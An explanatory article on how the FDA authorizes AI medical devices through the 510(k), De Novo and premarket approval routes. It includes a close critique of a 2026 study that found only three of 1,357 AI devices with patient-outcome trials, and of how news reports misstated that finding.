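# How AI medical devices reach the US market without outcome trials: the FDA's 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval routes

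## What must a medical device prove before it can be sold in the United States?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Its authority covers toothbrushes, infusion pumps and software, including well over a thousand devices that use artificial intelligence (AI), most of which work on medical images. About 96% of the AI devices came to market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one legally on sale. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three AI devices that had been tested for whether patients do better.

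What a maker must prove depends on whether its software is legally a device and, if so, how much risk the FDA sees in that type of device.

### When software counts as a device

US law defines a medical device by its intended purpose. *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, from the consultancy Hardian Health, quotes the definition, which covers any software "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing them. Two products with the same sensor can therefore be regulated differently. Under guidance that the FDA revised in January 2026, a wristband that estimates blood pressure can be sold without FDA review if its maker offers it only for general wellness and meets other conditions, but the maker needs FDA authorization to sell it for diagnosing hypertension.

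Congress narrowed the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016. The act took some clinical decision support software, meaning software that helps a clinician decide about a patient's care, out of the device category altogether. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, set out the four criteria that such software has to meet:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests on patient samples, or patterns and signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
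- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information.
- It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, about a patient's care.
- It gives the professional enough of the basis for a recommendation that he or she does not rely primarily on it.

Most AI devices fail the first criterion. Software that reads a CT scan, for example, analyzes a medical image, so it is a device no matter how well it explains its output. Software for patients and caregivers does not qualify for the exclusion either, because the third criterion requires a professional user.

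The harder cases are programs that turn a patient's record into a risk score or a single recommendation. In 2022 guidance, the FDA treated a risk score for a specific disease as failing the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that several critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, complained that the agency was adding conditions with arguably no basis in the statute. On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced that guidance with the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), without first asking for public comment. The agency did not concede that risk scores meet the criterion, but it announced "enforcement discretion" for some of them. These remain devices in law, but the FDA does not intend to make their makers seek authorization.

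Under the new guidance, a small difference in what a program predicts can decide whether it needs authorization. Gonzalez and Newberger describe the FDA's example of a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test. That program needs no authorization, but it would if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. They point out that the FDA has not explained how far ahead a program must predict to avoid needing authorization, and they worry that risk scores may harm patients if they aren't properly validated. A day after issuing the guidance, the FDA withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of software, as the law firm Sheppard Mullin reported in *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

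Some AI software that clinicians use does not need FDA authorization, so it has no authorization file and is not on the FDA's list of AI devices. Counts based on that list therefore miss it.

### Classes, controls and routes

Federal law sorts devices into three classes by how much regulation is needed to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* page describes Class I as low to moderate risk, Class II as moderate to high and Class III as high. General controls apply in every class unless the FDA exempts a type of device. They require makers to register with the agency, list their products, follow good manufacturing practice and report adverse events. These controls are enough for Class I devices, such as the manual toothbrush, and most devices in that class need no submission to the FDA before sale, according to AdvaMed's *General Overview*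 (2021), a guide from the device industry's trade association.

Class II is for devices that need more than general controls and that the FDA knows enough about to write special controls. These are requirements for one type of device, such as a performance standard or particular labeling. Powered wheelchairs, infusion pumps and most of the AI software that the FDA authorizes are in Class II. Special controls can include premarket data requirements and patient registries, so the FDA can already require clinical data from every maker of a given type of device.

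Class III is for devices that sustain life, are very important in preventing harm to health, or may carry an unreasonable risk, when the lighter controls are inadequate or the FDA lacks the information to tell whether they are adequate. Any type of device that was not on the market before the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 also falls into Class III automatically. Even a harmless AI program therefore starts in Class III if it has no precedent, and stays there until the FDA reclassifies it.

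Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of the device law, the maker notifies the FDA before marketing a device and names a predicate, the legally marketed device with which the agency will compare the new one. The FDA clears the new device if it finds the two substantially equivalent. In brief, this means that they have the same intended use and that no technological difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. The comparison replaces independent proof that the device benefits patients. A maker may still run a trial, and AdvaMed lists 510(k)s among the submissions for which companies gather clinical data. The agency usually decides within 90 days, counting only its own review time. The median AI device cleared in 2025 took 142 days from submission to clearance, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from IntuitionLabs, a consultancy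 that serves the industry.

A new type of device with no predicate falls into Class III by default. De Novo classification lets the FDA place it in Class I or II instead if lighter controls can manage its risks. According to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, general controls, alone or with special controls, must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for the intended use. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, the device can serve as a predicate, so the evidence in one file may set the standard for many later products. The agency aims to decide on each request within 150 review days.

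Premarket approval (PMA) applies to Class III devices. The applicant cannot rely on a predicate and must show, with evidence about the device itself, that it is safe and effective. This requires clinical evidence and often clinical trials, which make the route expensive, as Mesko (2026) notes in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

The FDA uses a different term for each route. When it launched its list of AI devices, it referred to 510(k) "clearance", a "granted" De Novo request and an "approved" PMA. "Authorized" covers all three. Trade writers and companies often use "FDA-approved" for everything. Mesko's title applies it to more than 1,600 devices, of which 21 have premarket approval. This usage wrongly implies that a cleared device went through the kind of review required for approval.

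### The FDA's list of AI devices

The FDA compiles its list of AI medical devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions, and also by device classification. Makers do not apply to be included. On the list's page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency explains this method and warns that the list is "not a comprehensive resource". A device may be left off if its summary never mentions AI, and a device whose summary has not yet been published is not added until a later update. Updates have been irregular, and the one in July 2025 was the first since September 2024 (Lenz, 2025, *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*).

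The gaps are large enough to affect research. In October 2023 the list had 691 entries. IntuitionLabs later counted 807 decisions up to the same date in the September 2026 version, so the 2023 list was missing about one in seven of the AI devices now known from that period. Anyone comparing two studies of the list has to check which version each used.

Each row of the list is one authorization. An updated version of an old product gets its own row if it went through a new submission, so the list contains fewer distinct products than rows. The FDA cautions that the summaries behind the rows omit most of what a maker may have submitted, so when a summary mentions no trial, that is weaker evidence than it seems that there was none.

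The peer-reviewed paper *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counts the devices by route, using the FDA's list as downloaded in March 2026. Of the 1,430 decisions made by the end of 2025, 1,376 were 510(k) clearances. A separate team reported the same 510(k) figure in the journal *Cureus*, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Both teams used the FDA's list, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the list is complete. The FDA's September 4, 2026 update brought the total to 1,614, with decisions up to June 29, and Mesko's tabulation of that total shows almost the same split by route.

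| Route | Decisions to the end of 2025 (Lee and Youn) | List as of September 2026 (Mesko) |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,376 (96.2%) | 1,553 (96.2%) |
| De Novo | 37 (2.6%) | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | 17 (1.2%) | 21 (1.3%) |
| Total | 1,430 | 1,614 |

Radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the entries (1,230 of the 1,614 in Mesko's count), followed by cardiovascular devices with 154 and neurology with 76. Lee and Youn found that radiology's share peaked at 85.5% in 2020–2022 and fell to 77.5% over the next three years. They suggest that radiology led because hospitals digitized images early, which gave developers large labeled archives, and because reading an image is a well-defined task. Their specialty labels refer to the FDA panel responsible for the device, not the people who use it, so a radiology-panel program that flags possible strokes may alert a neurologist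 or an emergency physician.

Not every radiology entry makes a diagnosis, either. Lee and Youn could not assign 465 of 1,094 radiology devices to a single kind of scan, because they were general software for processing or managing images. The need for an outcome trial is less obvious for software that sharpens or files images than for software that looks for cancer, and a headline total includes both.

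Mesko reports that by September 2026 the FDA had not authorized any device that uses generative AI, the kind that composes text or images, as chatbots do. The agency is still working out how to assess such devices. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it raised the possibility of assessing them somewhat as medical schools assess physicians, and it took comments until October 19.

### Accuracy, study design and outcomes

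Makers of diagnostic software usually describe its performance with a few standard measures, including sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a program checks 1,000 head CT scans for bleeding in the brain. A panel of expert radiologists provides the reference standard, the best available determination of the true diagnosis, and finds bleeding on 50 scans. The program flags 45 of those 50, so its sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it flags, is 90%. It correctly does not flag 855 of the 950 scans without bleeding, so its specificity, the share of healthy cases it does not flag, is also 90%. The other 95 scans are false alarms.

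Of the 140 scans this program flags, 45 show bleeding, so about a third of the alerts a doctor receives are correct. That proportion depends on how common bleeding is. If the maker tested the same program on 500 scans with bleeding and 500 without, it would flag 450 of the first group and 50 of the second. Nine in ten alerts would then be correct, although sensitivity and specificity would not have changed. This matters in practice because test sets often contain far more disease than a hospital sees.

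These programs typically give each scan a score and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen scan with bleeding scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The 1,000 scans make 47,500 such pairs, and with an AUC of 0.95, the scan with bleeding would score higher in roughly 45,000 of them. But a hospital runs the program at one threshold, and its doctors can't tell from the AUC alone how many bleeds the program will miss there.

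If the 1,000 scans came from a hospital's archive, the study is retrospective, meaning the investigators ran the software on existing data. In a prospective study, they set a plan before enrolling patients and collecting data. A randomized trial is a prospective study that assigns patients to groups by chance, for instance to have their scans analyzed with or without the software, so that the groups differ in little else.

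A patient-centered outcome is a result that patients experience, such as death, serious illness, readmission to hospital or loss of function. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of such an outcome. Sensitivity and the time before a radiologist opens a flagged scan are both surrogates. Even a prospective study of 1,000 new patients may measure only sensitivity. To learn whether the program helps, investigators would have to find out whether doctors treated the 45 patients with flagged bleeds sooner than they would have without it, whether more of those patients survived or kept the use of an arm, and whether anyone was harmed while staff worked through the 95 false alarms.

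## What did the August 2026 study of 1,357 AI devices count?

The study that found only three AI devices tested on patient outcomes appeared in the journal *PLOS Digital Health* on August 19, 2026. Torleif Lunde wrote it with Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto, whom several news reports name first, and four others. One of them, the intensive-care physician Leo Anthony Celi, founded MIT Critical Data, an international consortium that shares hospital data for research. Borfitz (2026), in *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices*, describes Celi as a vocal advocate of upending the present system. In the study, the team also argues for reform and proposes staged trials. They published their list of devices and trial numbers, so readers can check the count.

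The researchers looked for public evidence about each device and described what they found, which they called a "regulatory evidence census". They did not pool trial results to estimate how well AI devices work, or grade the trials with a formal tool for detecting bias.

### How the team searched

The team combined the FDA's list of AI devices with AI Central, a catalogue run by the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute. They removed duplicates by matching manufacturer, device name and FDA submission number, which left 1,357 devices authorized up to December 5, 2025. By March 2026, the FDA's list included 1,430 decisions made through the end of 2025. Late additions to the list and decisions made later in December probably explain most of the difference.

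The search for evidence had three phases:

1. An automated search of PubMed, the main index of medical journals, combined each device's name and manufacturer with five outcome terms: mortality, morbidity, length of stay, readmission and complications.
2. A second automated search collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages. The numbers refer to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of clinical studies.
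3. The team searched PubMed for those registration numbers, which journals often attach to papers, to find what each trial had published.

Reviewers then read each trial's registry record and entered its size, sponsor, endpoints and exclusions on a standard form. They settled disagreements by consensus but did not measure how often two reviewers agreed, because they considered most of the items factual. That is reasonable for sample size, but deciding whether an endpoint is patient-centered takes more judgment, and the figure of three depends on those decisions.

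The team classified each trial by its primary endpoint, the main measure that investigators name in advance. Patient-centered endpoints included death, stroke, heart attack, other serious illness and serious adverse events. They also included hospital admission or readmission, validated measures of quality of life, the ability to carry out daily activities or return to work, and symptoms that affect daily life. Sensitivity, specificity, AUC and technical measurements counted as surrogates. The team put workflow measures in a separate category of process endpoints, along with length of stay when a trial did not link it to a clinical event.

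If the maker of the previous section's program, which looks for bleeding on head CT scans, had run a trial with sensitivity as the primary endpoint and deaths as a secondary one, the team would have classed it as a surrogate study. But a trial designed only to show that a device causes few serious adverse events could count as patient-centered without testing whether the device helps anyone.

### From 1,357 devices to three

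The team could link 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Twelve devices (0.9%) had results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three (0.2%) had a trial with a patient-centered primary endpoint.

The three outcome trials may not all have been published. Lunde and co-authors included registered trials whether or not they had results, and sorted all 34 by primary endpoint. A trial could therefore be among the three because its investigators planned to count strokes, even if they had not yet reported how many there were. The paper draws these figures as a funnel, with patient outcomes at the narrow end after publication, so a reader could easily conclude that all three had been published.

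The article's text does not name the three devices or report whether patients did better with them. An accompanying spreadsheet lists the registration numbers of all 34 trials. "Tested on patient outcomes" means only that someone set out to measure such an outcome, not that the device improved it.

The share of devices with a registered trial varied greatly by specialty:

| Specialty | Share with a registered trial | Number of devices |
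|---|---|---|
| Smaller specialties combined | 14.8% | 13 of 88 |
| Neurology | 9.7% | 6 of 62 |
| Cardiovascular | 9.5% | 12 of 126 |
| Radiology | 0.3% | 3 of 1,059 |
| Anesthesiology | 0% | none of 22 |
| All devices | 2.5% | 34 of 1,357 |

Radiology devices lower the overall share with a registered trial. Outside radiology, 31 of 298 devices, or about one in ten, had one. Radiology's rate may be lower partly because makers can test the software on archived scans without enrolling anyone. The researchers advise caution in comparing specialties because several have only a handful of trials.

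### What the 34 trials were like

Most of the trials were small. Nine enrolled fewer than 100 people, 16 enrolled between 100 and 500, and nine enrolled more than 500. Companies sponsored 32 of them, an academic institution sponsored one, and a partnership sponsored one. Twenty-three took place only in the United States, ten were international, and the location of one was unclear.

Twenty of the devices were for diagnosis, seven were for screening, and three guided treatment. Consistent with this, the primary endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate in 28 trials, a process measure in three, and a patient-centered outcome in three. A company that sells diagnostic software has an obvious reason to test whether the diagnosis is right, but a trial designed for that usually can't show what happened to the patients afterwards.

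Only nine trials reported results for any subgroup: five by sex, four by age and three by race or ethnicity. None reported results by language, although some trials excluded people who did not speak English. Nearly all the trials excluded children. Neurology trials often excluded people with mental impairment, even though some of the patients the devices are meant for may have it.

Some of the exclusion percentages are less solid than they look because they come from few trials. According to the article, 42% of cardiovascular trials and 33% of radiology trials excluded pregnant women, which works out to five of 12 and one of three.

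The abstract describes all 34 as "registered prospective trials", but the team's table lists four of them as retrospective. The confusion probably arose because trials had to be "prospectively registered" to be included. Investigators can register a study before starting it and still run the software on old data. Without those four, 30 devices (2.2%) had a prospective study.

The abstract also states that 62% of the studies were observational, which matches 21 of the 34, but the body of the article does not repeat this figure. In an observational study, investigators record what happens without assigning anyone to a treatment or test, so most of the "trials" in the count were not trials in the sense many readers would assume.

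### What the search could have missed

The study's largest weakness is how the team linked trials to devices. The team took registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, so it could miss a trial that a device's page did not mention, even if the trial's registry record was public. 510k Database, a search site for clearance records, has the same limitation because it shows a trial only where the FDA's record explicitly refers to one.

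Trials that began after a device went on sale are especially easy to miss this way. The FDA's page describes the evidence behind the clearance, and a maker that starts an outcome trial two years later has no obvious reason to add it. The PubMed search could have found some of these trials, but researchers often refer to software by its function or its laboratory name, and a search for the product name would miss their papers. The five outcome terms are also narrower than the team's definition of a patient-centered outcome, because they leave out quality of life, disability and symptoms. The article gives no separate total for this search's results.

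In their methods, Lunde and co-authors mention only 510(k) summary pages as a source of trial numbers. The FDA publishes different documents for De Novo and PMA devices, and the researchers do not explain whether they searched those too. These routes account for only about 4% of AI devices, but PMA in particular requires clinical evidence, so a few trials there could noticeably change a count of three. The researchers refer readers to a supplement for a breakdown by route, but they also list as a limitation that they did not systematically record the route for every device.

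The researchers acknowledge other gaps. They could not open the full text of every summary page, did not systematically look for unregistered studies, and had no access to makers' private tests. In the reference list, the access dates are July 2025 for ClinicalTrials.gov and July and August for the two device lists. Those dates may be left over from a draft, but if the team did not repeat the trial search in December, its count of trials stops months before its count of devices.

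Other reviews suggest that the figure of 34 is well below the number of prospective studies makers have run. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* used the FDA's summaries and found 49 devices with prospectively collected data, though it covered only 691 devices, about half as many as the August 2026 study. RAPS (2025), a publication for regulatory professionals, reported on another review, which found that 505 of 903 devices had some clinical performance study at the time of clearance.

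The denominator is also flawed, because updated versions have their own submission numbers. Removing duplicates by number therefore probably leaves many versions of the same product in the list. If a maker ran a trial on version 2 and the FDA's page for version 3 does not mention it, version 3 counts as a device with no trial. Whether it should is debatable, since an update may change the software so much that the old trial no longer applies, or it may only add support for another brand of scanner.

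### Which studies must be registered

US law does not require makers to register most tests of AI software, so a missing registration does not necessarily mean that a maker hid anything. The rules are in part 11 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the law firm Epstein Becker Green points to a nine-page checklist for working out whether they cover a given study. As a rule of thumb, the firm says, makers must register interventional trials that need an investigational device exemption (IDE), unless they are feasibility studies. An interventional trial assigns people to a treatment or test according to a plan. An IDE lets investigators use an unauthorized device in a study, and they need one from the FDA if the device poses a significant risk. A feasibility study is a small early trial of whether a design works.

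The statute behind the rules covers somewhat more than the shortcut does. It applies to prospective studies that compare a device with a control in human subjects and measure health outcomes, which can include trials of devices the FDA has already cleared.

If the maker of the CT program runs it on 1,000 archived scans and compares the output with expert radiologists' readings, it does not have to register the study. The study is not prospective, because the scans already exist, and it is not interventional, because the maker does not assign patients to groups and the output cannot change anyone's treatment. The maker could also collect new scans as patients arrive and keep the program's output from their doctors. That study would be prospective but still observational, so the maker still would not have to register it. The law was written for trials like one in which the maker randomly assigns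 patients to have their scans read with or without the program, then counts deaths and disability in both groups.

Lunde and co-authors describe the 34 devices as coming from companies that "opted for transparency". That is probably right for the observational studies, which seem to be the majority, because the device makers had no duty to register them. Makers may have been required to register the other studies.

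The registration rules are a good reason to distrust 34 as a measure of how much testing makers do, because the most common kinds of test don't have to be registered. The rules affect the figure of three less. A controlled trial of health outcomes at a US hospital should be on ClinicalTrials.gov, so if the team missed one, the more likely reason is that nothing on the FDA's page led them to it. Trials outside the United States are harder to account for, because investigators there may use another country's registry, and the team included only trials on ClinicalTrials.gov.

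### How wrong could the count be?

If the search missed nine out of every ten outcome trials, the true number would be 30 devices instead of three, or 2.2% of the 1,357. The team would have had to overlook more than 130 devices with outcome trials for the true share to be one in ten. Outcome trials are expensive, and a company that has paid for one and liked the result has a strong reason to publicize it. The team could plausibly have missed several such trials, but it is very unlikely to have missed more than a hundred.

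The share also stays small with a smaller denominator. Leaving out the 465 or so radiology entries that are general image-processing or image-management software reduces the total to roughly 890. Three outcome trials would then be 0.3%, and 30 would be 3.4%.

The exact number is doubtful, but the conclusion that very few AI devices have a publicly traceable outcome trial is sound. The 2.5% figure is much weaker because it is the share of devices the team could connect to a registry entry, which isn't the same as the share that have had a prospective test.

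### How news reports described the finding

Several reports turned a count of public records into a claim about what makers had or hadn't done. The *AI Medical Devices* episode of the podcast Somewhere on Earth carried the line "Only 3 Tested on Patients". This is wrong, since most of the 34 registered studies enrolled patients and measured something other than their health. HealthDay reported that only three devices had been evaluated for "clinical effectiveness", which also goes too far. Testing whether a program finds bleeding on real patients' scans provides some clinical evidence, although it doesn't show that those patients benefit.

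The radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, wrote that most of the tools were not tested on outcomes "prior to regulatory clearance", but the study also allowed for trials done after clearance. A device that the FDA cleared in 2019 and a hospital tested in 2023 could have qualified. This makes the finding more striking in one respect, because many of the devices had been on sale for years and the team still found no outcome trial for them. But a device cleared in November 2025 had been available for only a few weeks, which was too little time to complete such a trial.

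Lunde and co-authors invite the mistake when they argue for new rules, writing that 97.5% of cleared devices "enter clinical use without a single registered prospective trial". Their data show only that they could not link 97.5% of the devices to a registered trial by the cutoff. epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026), a summary for clinicians, repeats the stronger claim in its own words, though it also warns that the count misses tests that makers never disclosed.

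Other reports misstated the study's figures or what they referred to. In a physician's newsletter, *1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested*, Ashoo (2026) wrote that 82% "of the devices" used diagnostic accuracy as their primary outcome. The figure refers to 28 of the 34 trials, so it covers about 2% of the devices. AuntMinnie applied the 62% figure to small, homogeneous study groups, when it refers to observational designs. The error is understandable because the abstract mentions both in the same sentence. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) gave the share of radiology devices with trials as 1% instead of 0.3%. It also described the study as covering devices with 510(k) clearance, though the 1,357 also include De Novo and PMA devices.

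ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) noted that the findings do not indicate that devices without public evidence are unsafe or ineffective. Shroff (2026) made the same point in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, and added that these devices' clinical benefit often remains unproven. The researchers agree that a lack of published evidence does not necessarily mean poor oversight, since the FDA receives reports that the public does not see. But they object that doctors and hospitals need access to the evidence to use it.

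A hospital deciding whether to buy one of these products should treat the figure of three mainly as a reason to ask for evidence. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the study's authors, told AuntMinnie that radiology practices should ask the vendor for the trial's registration number and primary endpoint, whether its participants resembled the practice's own patients, and who was excluded. If the team's search missed a vendor's outcome trial, the vendor can supply the registration number.

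## How does a device get cleared by being compared with an older one?

Nearly all AI devices on the US market have passed a test called substantial equivalence, which section 513(i) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines. 21 CFR 807.100(b) lists the same criteria. Reviewers apply them with a flowchart of five decisions, which the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains. They use the same flowchart, which first appeared in a 1986 memorandum, for catheters and knee implants as well as software.

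### The reviewer's five decisions

Suppose the maker of the program that looks for bleeding on head CT scans submits a 510(k). It names as its predicate an older program that does the same job with hand-written rules about brightness and shape. The new program uses a neural network trained on thousands of scans. The reviewer then has five decisions to make:

1. Is the predicate legally marketed? The older program is on sale after its own 510(k), so it qualifies.
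2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? Both flag suspected bleeding for a radiologist, so they do.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? If they did, the flowchart would lead straight to clearance. The neural network is a significant change in design, so the review continues.
4. Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If they do, the FDA finds the device not substantially equivalent. Here the reviewer decides that the questions are the same for both programs: how many bleeds they miss and how many false alarms they raise.
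5. Are the maker's test methods acceptable, and do the data show that the new program is as safe and effective as the old one? If so, the FDA clears it.

Almost any cleared product can serve as a predicate. So can a device that has a De Novo grant, one that the FDA has moved down from Class III, or one that was on sale before May 28, 1976 and does not need premarket approval. The regulation, reprinted in FindLaw's *FDA action on a premarket notification* (2025), excludes a device that the FDA took off the market or that a court found misbranded or adulterated. A product can remain eligible even if its maker voluntarily withdrew it because of a design fault. The predicate doesn't have to be the best product available.

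A maker may name several predicates, but the FDA does not allow a "split predicate", in which the intended use comes from one device and the technology from another that has a different use. The maker may also use a test method from another product, called a reference device. In the FDA's example, the maker of a knee implant with a new coating compares it with another coated knee implant, then tests the coating with methods already used for a hip implant.

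A device's intended use is its general purpose, which is broader than its indications for use, the disease and patients it is meant for. The FDA judges intended use from the maker's proposed labeling. The indications may differ from the predicate's as long as a comparison still makes sense. Under FDA guidance, reviewers should pay particular attention to a switch between diagnosis and screening, a new part of the body, a new group of patients or a new setting, such as the home. If the CT program were for children and its predicate for adults, the reviewer would have to consider whether that difference made the comparison unreliable.

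A maker's claims about a device can determine whether the maker has to run an outcome trial. The guidance describes a surgical device cleared to ablate, or destroy, heart tissue, whose maker then wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The FDA considers this a new intended use that requires premarket approval, and adds that the effectiveness assessment "warrants a clinical outcome study". By the same reasoning, if the maker of the CT program claims only that it flags bleeding, the maker has to show only that. A claim that the program prevents disability would need evidence about disability, so a maker that can sell it on the narrower claim has little reason to make the wider one.

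For AI, the fourth decision is the most open to argument. The FDA defines a different question as one that did not apply to the predicate and that poses a significant concern for the new device. Replacing a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos with a laser raises such a question, because heat could harm the embryo. So does a sterilization indicator that uses genetically engineered bacteria, because some bacteria could survive without giving off the signal, and staff would wrongly conclude that the load was sterile.

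A neural network can also fail in ways that hand-written rules do not, for example on scans from a brand of scanner missing from its training data. The FDA has still cleared many AI devices with non-AI predicates. Its reviewers must have treated the new kinds of failure as part of the old question of how often the software is wrong, which test data can answer. That is reasonable if the test scans resemble those the software will be used on in hospitals, but scans from two hospitals with the same scanner can't show how often the software will be wrong elsewhere.

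Few refusals result from the second or fourth decision. An FDA audit attributed about 10% of refusals to a new intended use, and the agency rarely refuses a device because it raises different questions. A device refused for either reason goes into Class III, and its maker has to seek a De Novo grant or premarket approval. If the data were inadequate, the maker can instead collect more and submit another 510(k).

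Under a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a maker that presents clearance as official approval is misbranding its product.

### When the FDA can ask for clinical data

Reviewers request evidence in steps. They first consider whether a description of the design is enough, which it seldom is. They then ask for laboratory tests, including software validation, followed by animal or biocompatibility studies where these apply. The FDA may request clinical data if it cannot tell from the other evidence whether the devices are equivalent. In 2014 it reported doing so for fewer than 10% of the 510(k)s in its Office of Device Evaluation. A separate office handled radiology at the time, so the figure is not very informative about AI software.

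The guidance gives three common reasons for requesting clinical data: the new device has somewhat different indications, its technology differs significantly, or laboratory tests cannot reproduce how people will use it. In one FDA example that closely fits AI, a maker that changes how its software analyzes a patient's anatomy may have to test the new version on patients to show that it performs as well as the old one. Such a test can measure accuracy without following what happens to the patients.

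Under the "least burdensome" provision, which Congress passed in 1997, the FDA may ask only for information necessary to decide whether a device with different technology is equivalent to its predicate. The law now defines "necessary" as "the minimum required information" that would support that decision. The provision leaves the standard for clearance unchanged, but it stops the FDA from requesting more evidence than the standard requires. If a test on 1,000 scans shows that the CT program finds bleeds as well as its predicate, the reviewer cannot demand a trial that counts deaths, even if hospitals would find it useful. The reviewer could do so only if the special controls for that type of device already required such a trial.

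Many scanners and image-enhancing software products have very general indications, such as producing images of the whole body. Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that makers generally support these indications with laboratory tests and overall ratings of image quality, and don't report how well doctors can find a particular disease on the images. The authors work at the FDA but were giving their own views. One reason they give for the policy is that requiring a clinical study for every possible task would not be the least burdensome approach.

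They also describe a study that shows the risk. Three readers rated low-dose CT images reconstructed with AI slightly higher than standard-dose images, at 3.6 against 3.4 out of 5. But they found only 136 of 161 liver metastases on the AI images, compared with 159 on the standard ones. Image-quality ratings alone would not have revealed the missed metastases. The study changed both the dose and the software, so the AI may not have caused the drop in detection.

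In September 2023 the FDA issued a set of draft guidances. One encouraged makers to choose predicates that had been through well-established tests, performed at least as well as expected, and had no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. Another added a newly discovered or increased risk with the predicate as a fourth reason to request clinical data. Both were still drafts in early 2025. Even if finalized, they would be recommendations, and the statute would still let a maker choose a weaker predicate.

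### Why the law relies on comparison

Until 1976, Congress did not require devices to be reviewed before sale. Its 1962 law requiring proof that drugs work did not cover devices, although devices were becoming more complex, according to a handbook from PLI, a legal education organization.

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 put new types of device into Class III by default, but made an exception for products equivalent to something already on the market. Without that exception, a second company's ordinary scalpel would have needed premarket approval while the first company's stayed on sale. The 510(k) therefore served to classify devices as well as review them, and a cleared device still takes the class of its predicate, the older device it was compared with. Congress added the current definition of substantial equivalence in 1990, largely writing into law what FDA reviewers were already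 doing.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected a manufacturer's argument that federal clearance protected it from claims under state law. Lora Lohr had sued after her pacemaker failed. The Court reasoned that the 510(k) process was concerned with equivalence rather than safety, and noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) compared with 1,200 on a premarket approval. The pacemaker part in question had been on the market since the early 1980s, so the Court was describing a review that predated the 1990 definition, which requires a technologically different device to be "as safe and effective" as one already on sale.

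In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which the FDA had asked to review the 510(k) process, recommended replacing it. Its committee argued that comparison with an older device could not establish that a new one was safe and effective when many of the original predicates had never been systematically assessed. It proposed a system combining review before sale with better monitoring afterwards, but did not conclude that the devices in use were unsafe. The FDA replied that the process should not be eliminated, but that the agency was open to ideas for improving it.

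In its 2014 guidance, the FDA defends this route on the grounds that safety and effectiveness underlie every comparison. A reviewer relies partly on the agency's earlier finding that the predicate is reasonably safe and effective, and concentrates on how the new device differs. Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, calls this the right approach for most medical devices and says that 98% of those that need premarket review take this route. Comparison saves work when a product is well understood, since another trial of a familiar catheter might teach doctors very little. But the argument for comparison depends on someone having properly tested the predicate for the purpose it shares with the new device.

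### How chains of predicates form

Each cleared device can become the predicate for the next, and reviewers compare a device only with the predicate its maker names. Through this process, which critics call "predicate creep", a series of modest changes can lead to a product very different from the first one.

Muehlematter and colleagues (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of these devices were compared directly with devices without AI. In some radiology and hematology chains, the last predicate with an AI component dated from 2001. The AI's task also changed often along the chains, especially in radiology, and the researchers considered these changes a safety concern. They found only a few recalls that might have affected the AI components,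 so their concern came mainly from how the devices were compared.

The pattern had hardly changed by 2024. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, identified the main predicate for 155 of the 159 AI devices cleared that year. These devices relied on 141 different predicates, 50 of which (35%) did not use AI. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the team counted a predicate as AI only if it was on the FDA's incomplete list of AI devices.

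Half of the predicates had been on the market for 2.2 years or less, though the oldest dated from 2006. Only 14 of the 141 predicates were used for more than one of the 2024 devices. All but four of the 141 had themselves been cleared through the 510(k) route, by comparison with a still earlier device. If each predicate is about two years older than the device compared with it, a chain of comparisons can pass through five products in a decade.

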